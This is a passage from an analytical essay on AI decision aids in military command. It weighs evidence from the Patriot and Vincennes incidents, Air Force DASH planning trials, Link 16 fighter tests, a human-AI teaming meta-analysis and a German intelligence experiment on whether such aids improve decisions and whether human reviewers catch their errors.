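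The size of the failure therefore depends on whether reviewers actually check what they approve, and Hawley (2017) is pessimistic about this in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the Patriot air-defence system for over 35 years, found that officials considered human control adequate even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. In Hawley's judgement, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Long periods of success also make crews complacent, so after the detector's 99 good days, its reviewers would be inclined to approve whatever it produced on the hundredth. Hawley calls the present state of automation a "dangerous middle ground", where machines still need people to intervene at critical moments but people are poor at doing so.

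Recent critics expect the same of AI. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that recommendations that arrive faster than people can question them may make judgement merely procedural. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that the authoritative look of AI output can encourage people to defer to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that supervision turns into "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions. The sceptics disagree about the remedy. Scharre thinks that teams of people and machines will usually do best. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that such teams alone would not be enough to prevent unintended harm from autonomous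 weapons.

Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* replies that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and commanders decide. This fairly describes the procedure, but a reviewer could follow it and still approve everything.

### People make terrible mistakes too

The main objection to this case is that armies bombed the wrong buildings and shot at their own side long before they had computers. Scharre accepts this, and adds that people also commit atrocities on purpose. Hawley accepts that operators working by hand could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued in 2018 that common fears about military AI do not account for how forces actually use weapons, as one part of a larger process. It also argued that the dangers people usually cite pose a low risk of civilian casualties and friendly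 fire.

Sceptics answer that a machine's mistakes repeat. A tired officer who misreads an image gets one target wrong, and a colleague may catch it, whereas a flaw in a shared detector affects every headquarters that uses it at once, and colleagues who use the same detector are less likely to notice. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because officers who attend the same schools and consult the same databases also share some mistakes.

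In the example above, the detector makes half as many mistakes as the analysts, even with the bad day included, so repetition alone is not enough reason to prefer the analysts. A sceptic also has to show that 500 mistakes in one day do more harm than 500 spread over a month. They might, because a force can survive scattered losses to friendly fire, but a day of mass friendly fire could lose a battle, and a burst of mistaken strikes during a crisis could start a war. The case for preferring the analysts is much weaker for routine strikes in a war already under way.

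### What would count against it

Several findings would weaken the sceptics' case. Testers could plant known errors in a target list and vary the pace of review. If reviewers caught as many errors at 100 targets an hour as at ten, and still did so after months of good performance by the software, their approval would be more than a formality. Testers could also switch off the software without warning. If officers who had always worked with AI then planned as well as officers trained by hand, Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would not apply to them. Records showing that an AI system's mistakes were as scattered as those of analysts working separately would undermine the prediction of rare, large failures.

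A few years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each time some other condition for a catastrophe was missing. A low rate of near misses would be better evidence, provided units reported them honestly.

Sceptics can point to at least one prediction made in advance. Hawley says he wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about its reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, 11 years before Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. But he admits that specialists like himself are much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than when or how often, and a commander deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how often.

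## The case that results depend on data, task and organisation

A third view holds that nobody can give a general error rate for AI in command, because software that is dependable in a supply depot can be dangerous in a headquarters that chooses targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) supply the theory behind this view in *Prediction and Judgment*, arguing that AI makes only one part of a decision easier and that people will matter more in war as a result.

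### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

The argument comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, which should likewise raise the value of good data and of human judgement about goals. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the same two scholars' summary of their study in The National Interest, attributes the success of companies such as Amazon and FedEx with AI to their investment in both. Armies have more trouble getting either, because the enemy hides and deceives, and governments and allies disagree about what they are fighting for.

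The theory divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match the four stages of Boyd's loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes labelling an object in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person's decision to carry an umbrella also depends on how much they mind getting wet.

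Suppose a detector gives an 80% chance that the long vehicle in the valley is a missile launcher rather than a lorry. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a lorry. On average, a strike does more good than harm when the chance of a launcher is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). A commander who considers the harm three times as large as the benefit needs a chance above 75% and would strike, while one who considers it nine times as large needs a chance above 90% and would wait. Improving the detector would not determine which commander is right about the relative size of the harm. Any decision to strike on uncertain evidence implies some weighing of benefit against harm, even where doctrine rules out deciding by formula alone.

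A commander can sometimes make one judgement in advance that covers thousands of cases. The "pre-approved" authorities in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy would work this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect such rules to concentrate decisions at the top of the chain of command. Where cases differ too much for a rule, somebody has to judge each prediction as it arrives, and junior personnel will do much of this judging.

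### Sorting military tasks

The 2020 paper sorts tasks by how much good data exists and how clearly people can state what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Software has the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and software work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

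Logistics is the easiest case for AI because peacetime bureaucracies keep long records of fuel, spare parts and deliveries, and everyone agrees that the parts should arrive on time. Even so, a good supply system could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Air defence does not appear in the grid, but by the grid's criteria it belongs in two places. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the impact point of a ballistic missile as an example of something software can reasonably predict, because the physics is well understood. Tracking a missile therefore belongs with logistics. Telling a hostile aircraft from a friendly one is harder, because a crew may see very few hostile ones before a war starts. The goal is clear but the data are thin, which is the risky combination, and the Patriot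 shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 fit it.

Even missile defence can run short of data. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas pointed out that the software had to assume what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of battle. He also noted that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. A nuclear missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

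Targeting falls into several categories of the grid. Ranges and exercises can produce plenty of images of vehicles, but it is difficult to decide how much danger to civilians a strike justifies, so most targeting requires people and software to work together. When a database is out of date, the same work falls into the risky category. Campaign strategy is a task where people have the advantage. In 2022 almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine using the best data available, and neither government could have learned from any dataset what the war was worth to it.

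### Conditions for using an aid

Two publications from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offer commanders advice based on this kind of reasoning. Probasco and colleagues look at an aid's scope, its data and the people who use it.

A tool that works out what a sniper could see from a given spot has a narrow scope, so testers can check it thoroughly. Companies have also advertised something closer to an all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a vehicle. Operators will probably use such a system for tasks that nobody has tested. Location also matters, since a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany. Some uncertainty will remain however good the aid is. An enemy commander's next move is much harder to predict than the weather,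 and weather forecasts are reliable for only about a week ahead, even though the weather obeys known laws and instruments measure it constantly.

Combat data are scarce because combat is rare and both sides conceal what they are doing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that this shortage also limits testing, because testers often need more data than they can collect and cannot try every uncommon situation. An aid is therefore likely to be least accurate in the situations its owners have been least able to test.

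CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends several precautions:

- Commanders should specify when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use an aid.
- Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
- Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with the people who test the system.
- A designated officer should record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, as safety officers already do with accidents.

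These proposals are sensible, but measuring how much they help would require comparing units that follow them with units that do not. They also fit poorly with Hegseth's order to bring new commercial models into use within 30 days of release, because a unit that had certified its operators on one language model would have to consider recertifying them for the next.

### How people and AI perform together

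The grid assigns much of intelligence and planning to people working with software. This assumes that the combination is useful. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption on civilian tasks. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, all of which reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

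The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
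| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI beats people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination showed a gain on creative tasks and a loss on decision tasks, and the difference between them was statistically significant. However, the gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero.

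One team of researchers used software that was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the software, which was worse than the software alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the software are also better at judging when to overrule it. Showing users an explanation or the software's confidence made no significant difference on average.

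For a force that must keep a person in charge of strikes, the comparison with people alone is a good reason to adopt an aid. The other comparisons cast doubt on the expectation that a human check improves accuracy. If a detector becomes better than the analysts who review its output, their corrections may make the results less accurate. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the reviewer's main job is to weigh the consequences of a strike, which an accuracy score does not measure.

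The technology in the studies is now out of date. AI has improved a great deal since June 2023, so people are probably the weaker partner in more tasks than they were then. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Results varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation is still unexplained.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, helps explain when software outperforms people by re-examining the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than experts. The finding applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it concerns only average performance. Logistics fits the first two conditions much better than campaign strategy does. The restriction to average performance matters to a commander for whom one disastrous mistake outweighs many small successes.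 *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies a task closer to military command, comparing how West Point cadets and civilians identify targets.

Military planning is partly a creative task. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports that an aid called CADET produced plans almost a hundred times faster without loss of quality. This older result is roughly in line with the meta-analysis.

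### Whether "it depends" explains anything

If a theory attributes every success to good data and every failure to bad data, no result can disprove it. The grid is open to this criticism because its example of a risky task, "targeting error", is actually a result. A reader can put a targeting system in that category after it fails and in another if it works. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever enemy to change the problem once AI has become good at solving it, which is plausible but could be used to explain away any failure. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, goes further and calls the implications of AI for national security "extremely ambiguous, or underdetermined". However, that claim is about deterrence and the causes of war, and the performance of a particular aid is easier to determine.

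The way out is to classify a task before anyone sees the results. Lindsay discusses eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for machine learning in general:

1. The task has well-defined inputs and outputs.
2. Large sets of digital examples exist, or somebody can create them.
3. Goals are clear and feedback shows whether the system met them.
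4. The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Users can tolerate some errors.
7. The thing the system learns about changes slowly.
8. The task needs no physical dexterity or mobility.

Forecasting demand for spare parts meets nearly all of these conditions in peacetime, while choosing where to open an offensive fails most of them. Lindsay thinks every condition except tolerance for error is generally hard to meet in war, and even that one is not met in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. The seventh condition also means that if AI speeds up war, it makes the conditions for its own success harder to meet. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes measures of how well a system represents a situation, reasons about it and adapts to feedback, which could serve the same purpose. Independent officers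 could score 30 tasks on such a list, and testers could then measure how well the aids perform on them. The theory would be of little use to a commander if the officers could not agree on the scores or the scores did not predict which aids worked.

Another objection is that prediction and judgement are harder to separate than the theory requires. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when language-model agents combine and interpret intelligence, they displace human judgement long before a commander sees the result. What an agent treats as important determines what its summary includes, and the officer who approves the strike then weighs only the consequences included there. The claim that judgement has become more valuable may still hold, but this objection undermines the assumption that people will still exercise it.

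### What the view predicts

Applied to the four tasks, with air defence divided in two, the theory makes predictions that tests could contradict.

| Task | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Large, steady gains with little supervision | Aids do no better than existing methods even with good peacetime records |
| Air defence: tracking missiles | Fast and accurate against known types | Frequent errors against types the software already knows |
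| Air defence: identifying aircraft | Good test scores, then serious errors when war brings unfamiliar behaviour | Error rates in war as low as in tests |
| Targeting | More targets found, with quality depending on current data and capable reviewers | Equally sound strikes with stale data or untrained reviewers |
| Campaign strategy | More options but little improvement in the choice | Staffs with AI repeatedly beat equally able staffs without it, against live opponents in unfamiliar scenarios |

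The theory also predicts that armed forces using AI will need more skilled people and more coordination, and that the added complexity will cause delay and confusion. The evidence on staffing so far seems to count against the theory. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A fair count would also include the programmers, data specialists and contractors who keep the system running, and any analysts whose work moved elsewhere. If the total still fell sharply and the strikes were just as sound, the prediction that AI requires more skilled people would be wrong for targeting, one of the tasks where it matters most.

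## Do planning aids give better decisions or only faster ones?

Supporters and sceptics both expect AI to make planning faster, but they disagree about whether it will make the plans sounder. Evidence from earlier decision aids is more helpful on this question than one might expect, although the best-measured gain came from a device that showed pilots where everyone was and did no planning.

### Fighters with and without a data link

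In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the US Air Force compared two groups of F-15 fighters. One group had only voice radio, and the other also had Link 16, a data link that displays aircraft positions in the cockpit. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties as part of their regular training, in mock fights that ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. A radar aircraft directed the F-15s in every fight, and the opposing force's capability stayed the same.

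| | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | With Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

In daytime fights, the F-15s without the data link lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down, while those with it lost about 12. Few decision aids have evidence this good. The opponents were live pilots trying to win, the number of sorties was large, and the measure was the result of the fight rather than someone's opinion of a plan.

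The Air Force's figures did not explain the improvement, so the Pentagon asked RAND to look for the cause. Over the radio, a controller can describe about three aircraft every ten seconds. RAND's worked example has four F-15s, four opponents and the radar aircraft, so describing all nine takes 30 seconds. RAND treated a spoken report as useless after ten seconds because the jet would have moved too far by then. Pilots with only a radio therefore had to keep a partly outdated map in their heads while listening for the next report. A Link 16 network can carry 128 aircraft reports a second, and the map appears on a screen.

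Pilots told RAND that this freed time and allowed better tactics. They could make more attacks before fuel ran low. The wingman, who would otherwise have patrolled defensively, could attack as well. Pilots could approach from a favourable position before their own radar had detected the enemy, and one fighter could chase an opponent towards others waiting with their radars off.

RAND concluded that better information had led to better decisions, which supports the network-centric argument, but its evidence for this is much weaker than its evidence on kill ratios. On a scale from 0 to 1, RAND scored the quality of decisions at 0.2 with voice alone and 1.0 with Link 16. Nobody had recorded the pilots' decisions. RAND instead estimated whether pilots would have known enough to use the four tactics in the opening moments of one illustrative fight, and it called its own list of what each tactic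 required "notional". It formally interviewed two pilots and discussed the findings with four more. John Garstka, who had helped write the network-centric argument, monitored the project for the Pentagon. RAND acknowledged that it lacked the data for a fully conclusive analysis.

Link 16 clearly improved results, probably in part through better decisions. Speed and quality are hard to separate in a dogfight, where a decision that would have been right may be wrong ten seconds later. A headquarters planning the next day's strikes has more time, so it may benefit less from the same increase in speed.

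More networking doesn't always help. In 2006 RAND published results from tens of thousands of simulated runs of small ground battles in a town. Too little communications capacity could halve a force's effectiveness, as measured by losses, but adding more eventually brought smaller gains. By some measures better networking made the outcome worse, and some forces lacked the right mix of units to use what they learned. RAND warned that the results might depend on its assumptions and that this kind of simulation needed more validation.

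### DART

American forces used a planning aid called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) in 1990 and 1991 to schedule the movement of troops and equipment to the Gulf. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks by older methods. DARPA, which had funded DART, said that this one application more than repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI.

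These claims are about time and money, and don't establish that the schedules were better, for example that units arrived closer to the dates their commanders wanted. The claim about repayment also comes from the agency that had spent the money, and it depends on assumptions about what planners would have done without the tool. Still, a transport plan that takes weeks to produce may be out of date when it is finished, so an equally good plan in a few hours would have been an improvement. DART is good evidence for the value of speed in logistics, but it provides little evidence about the choice between courses of action.

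### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning aids in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week trial, programmers from private companies and the Air Force wrote tools for one step of the planning process. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets, then used the tools in a simulated war. Most of the published figures come from officers involved in the trials or from Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs.

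| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step tested | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Which weapon system suits a target | Full courses of action |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Up to 90% faster |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | Thirty times as many options | No comparison published |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

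In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, as saying that software can "improve decision quality", but his figures support a more modest claim. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and gave three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", and if that means the same share of wrong answers, the number of wrong answers also tripled. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force more cautiously described the result as more decisions with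 no fall in quality.

The order of the runs is also a problem, because crews did the unaided run first and so had some practice before they used the software. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could hide a small loss of quality caused by the software. Having half the crews use the software first would have dealt with this.

DASH-2 followed in July, and officials described its speed in different ways. Colonel John Ohlund, then the director, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By those figures the software finished 120 times faster, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster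 than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and got 400. Claude's figures also imply about three times as many options, whereas Ohlund reported thirty times as many. The two officers may have been describing different tools or runs, but a commander couldn't use any of these numbers without knowing what each one measures.

Claude also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The trade press reports of unusable plans mostly go back to these remarks, which Claude made at a single conference in September 2025. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, gave some separate confirmation when he told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

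None of this contradicts the official finding that accuracy was "on par with human performance", which Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. People also choose the wrong weapon. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised the figure above 90%. Claude plausibly blamed the faults on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. A tool developed for a year, with the stronger models available in late 2026, should make fewer of these mistakes.

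### DASH-3

The third trial, in September 2025, produced the best evidence so far that AI can improve plans as well as speed up planning. American, Canadian and British personnel planned tasks such as an airstrike, the diversion of aircraft from a damaged base and the protection of a drifting Navy ship. They took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid. Ohlund told Henley that the software took less than a minute and that the best tool scored 97%.

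Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points. The Air Force did not publish the number of plans, but the tool must have produced at least 29 and the people at least 21, because no smaller totals give success rates that round to 97% and 48%. Even with so few plans, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 83% to 99% for the tool and from about 28% to 68% for the people. These intervals assume that the plans are independent. If one crew misread a missile's range and repeated the mistake in five plans, the true uncertainty would be larger.

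The conditions of the trial explain at least part of the gap. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund was open about them:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One of them had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
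- The participants normally work on classified networks with real performance data. For the trial they had unclassified approximations, which they had to learn from about 20 pages of briefing documents.
- They had one hour and worked under deliberate stress. Many forgot or misremembered the new figures, whereas, as Ohlund put it, "The computer does not forget."
- The company behind the 97% tool had prepared the briefing material for it by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages.

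The first three conditions are partly a fair test, because a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems, tired staff and too much to read. Software that reliably retains 20 pages would be valuable then. But the trial does not show how the tool would compare with an experienced joint staff using its own systems and data, which a commander would want to know before changing how a headquarters works.

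The company's preparation matters more, because the published planning time apparently leaves it out. If specialists spent a day making the data readable, the tool's first plan took a day and a minute. They could reuse that work for every later problem, so it would add little time per plan in a long campaign with stable data. It would add much more if the enemy fielded a new missile or an ally sent its data in another format.

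The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the human crews as a group. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, but the Air Force did not publish the tools' average score or the best human crew's score. The best tool's 97% is relevant because a buyer can choose that tool, but a fair comparison would use the best crew's score. The winner of any contest also tends to do a little worse the next time, because winning usually takes some luck.

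Henley reports that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The 97% score is therefore poor evidence that developers had fixed the DASH-2 fault of choosing infrared sensors for use in cloud.

Producing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, nearly eliminating one would shorten the process by less than 8%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

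The Air Force has not published who judged the plans, what made one "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Blind judging matters because software tends to produce neat, complete-looking plans, which a judge may score too generously, or too harshly if they distrust machines. The judges also scored plans on paper, whereas the Link 16 trial counted aircraft shot down.

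The most useful missing figure is the score for people and software together, because the Air Force intends its battle managers to work with these tools. The 48% is for people alone, and the 97% is for the software's recommendations. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If battle managers fix the remaining 20%, the joint score could be higher than 97%. If they also change plans that were already sound, it could be lower, as Vaccaro and colleagues found for many civilian decisions.

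### Why more options are not enough

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. Officials present such numbers as a benefit in themselves. More options make it more likely that at least one is sound. But if 70% of a tool's options are sound, three options give a 97% chance of including a sound one, and the difficulty after that is choosing it.

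Suppose a commander has ten minutes to review a set of options, spends equal time on each, discards any that look flawed and picks at random from the rest. Suppose also that the commander never discards a sound option, but is less likely to catch a flawed one when there is less time for each.

| Options | Time for each | Bad options caught | Chance that the chosen plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
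| 3 | 200 seconds | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 60 seconds | 50% | 82% |
| 300 | 2 seconds | None | 70% |

The shares of bad options caught are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. If the commander could check 300 options as reliably as three, the chosen plan would be sound 96% of the time in both cases. The extra options have no effect by themselves, but they do harm when they use up the time for checking.

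The DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations, so in practice the commander would look only at the top of the list. Ranking helps if the software's scores reflect what makes a plan work, but it is dangerous if the software misses a flaw that also makes a plan look attractive. A tool that ignores cloud, for instance, will rate an infrared weapon as highly on an overcast day as on a clear one. Suppose 5% of options have a hidden flaw that always lifts them to the top. The chance that the first recommendation is flawed is 14% with three options and 40% with ten, and with 300 it is almost certain. This is the worst case, and flaws that don't affect the ranking would not increase the risk in this way, but it is a reason to test the top recommendation as well as the average one.

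Ohlund argues that long lists keep alternatives open as the situation changes, which is right if the staff can recheck the second choice when the first becomes impossible. Long lists can also include an option no one had considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the natural choice for investigating a target was a reconnaissance aircraft, but that a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. One good suggestion like this is more useful than hundreds of variations on an airstrike. But Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems, and someone who wouldn't have thought of an option may also struggle to judge it.

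Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, would begin by using AI for narrow tasks. He says in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that people can check the machine's work on such tasks because they still have a fairly good intuition of what the result should look like. Starting with these tasks limits the benefit as well as the risk, since the most valuable suggestions may be those that go against intuition.

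### Intelligence analysis with equal time

A German experiment avoids several weaknesses of the DASH trials. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 30 soldiers into two groups and gave each group 30 minutes. One soldier was excluded for technical reasons, leaving 14 who used an AI tool and 15 who did not. Because both groups had equal time, any difference in their scores is a difference in quality.

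The soldiers, intelligence students aged 20 to 33, had to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017. They had 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to it. The AI group could ask questions in ordinary German, read automatic summaries and see names and places highlighted. The other group had the same screen with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced military analysts did the task without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the standard.

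The AI group scored more than six and a half points higher on average and did better on 20 of the 21 questions. Its estimates of the likelihood of various claims were also closer to the experts', although the soldiers were no more confident in their estimates. The gains were clearest on short factual questions, such as who controlled the town. The researchers found no significant difference on three groups of questions that called for longer, more argumentative answers.

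Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps less as questions become more complex and ambiguous. That fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, but the experiment is too small to establish the pattern. With groups of 14 and 15, the researchers could reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit on the harder questions. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that the gain on factual questions was significantly larger than the gain on complex ones, not just that the first gain was significant and the second was not.

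Two of the questions were tricks whose correct answer was "none" or "nothing". One was about which other nations had taken part in the American airstrike that followed the gas attack. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to answer the question. Intelligence officers often need to know when there is no evidence of something, so this is a serious fault in an analyst's tool, even if the tool raises the average score.

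The experiment is good evidence that an aid can improve the factual part of an analysis under time pressure, but it did not measure speed. The groups with and without AI both took 30 minutes, because that was the limit, and both answered fewer questions well as time ran out. The researchers also suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took 3 hours 49 minutes on average, but the group without AI also took far less time than the experts.

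### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three DASH steps in one trial, called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons and other capabilities that could do it, and a third added the support they would need, with each tool working from the previous one's output. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early results again pointed to much faster decisions, although the analysis was unfinished. Neither Ohlund nor the official account gave the share of plans that were valid.

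That share matters more once the tools are linked, because errors accumulate. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, about 91% of finished plans will have no errors. At 70% a step, the figure drops to 34%. Across all 13 steps, even 97% accuracy at each would leave about a third of plans with at least one error. Later steps might catch some of these errors, and some would be harmless, but high accuracy on one step is still a poor measure of the whole chain's accuracy.

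The plans did get better during MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, as reporting "a remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action in the second week. Programmers sat behind the battle managers and changed the software as the managers complained. Ding recommends this kind of early contact with users, and it seems to work. But the second week's results probably overstate how well the tools would perform elsewhere, because the developers had adapted them to these users and this kind of problem, and the users had had another week of practice. A trial with a new crew, a new scenario and no programmers in the room would show how much of the improvement lasts.

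The Air Force could publish more. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH trial in which the research laboratory's software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened, and operators and developers could see the results at once. The public account contains no performance figures. Ohlund says that future trials will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to the decisions senior commanders face. These trials will also be harder to score, because several plans may be valid and the judges will have to decide which is best. Playing the plans out against a live opponent, as the F-15 pilots did, would give the judges firmer evidence.

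## Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

The best planning tool in the DASH-3 trial produced an invalid plan about once in every 30 attempts, and staff using it would have to notice which plan was invalid. Nearly every force that uses AI in command relies on people to catch such errors. Official inquiries into two air-defence disasters and several false warnings of nuclear attack make it possible to compare what earlier machines displayed with what their crews believed. The inquiries cannot show how often operators catch mistakes, because commanders seldom convene one when an operator corrects the mistake. Recent experiments have begun to measure how often people follow wrong advice.

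### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows them on screens in its control room. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, and was climbing on its way to Dubai. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. About seven minutes passed between the radar's first detection and the order to fire, and the captain knew of a possible threat for only about the last four minutes.

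The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony differ on almost every important point.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending towards the end; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
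| Transponder code | A type that airliners use, throughout | One that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, just over three miles from its centre line | Off the usual airline route and moving into an attack position |

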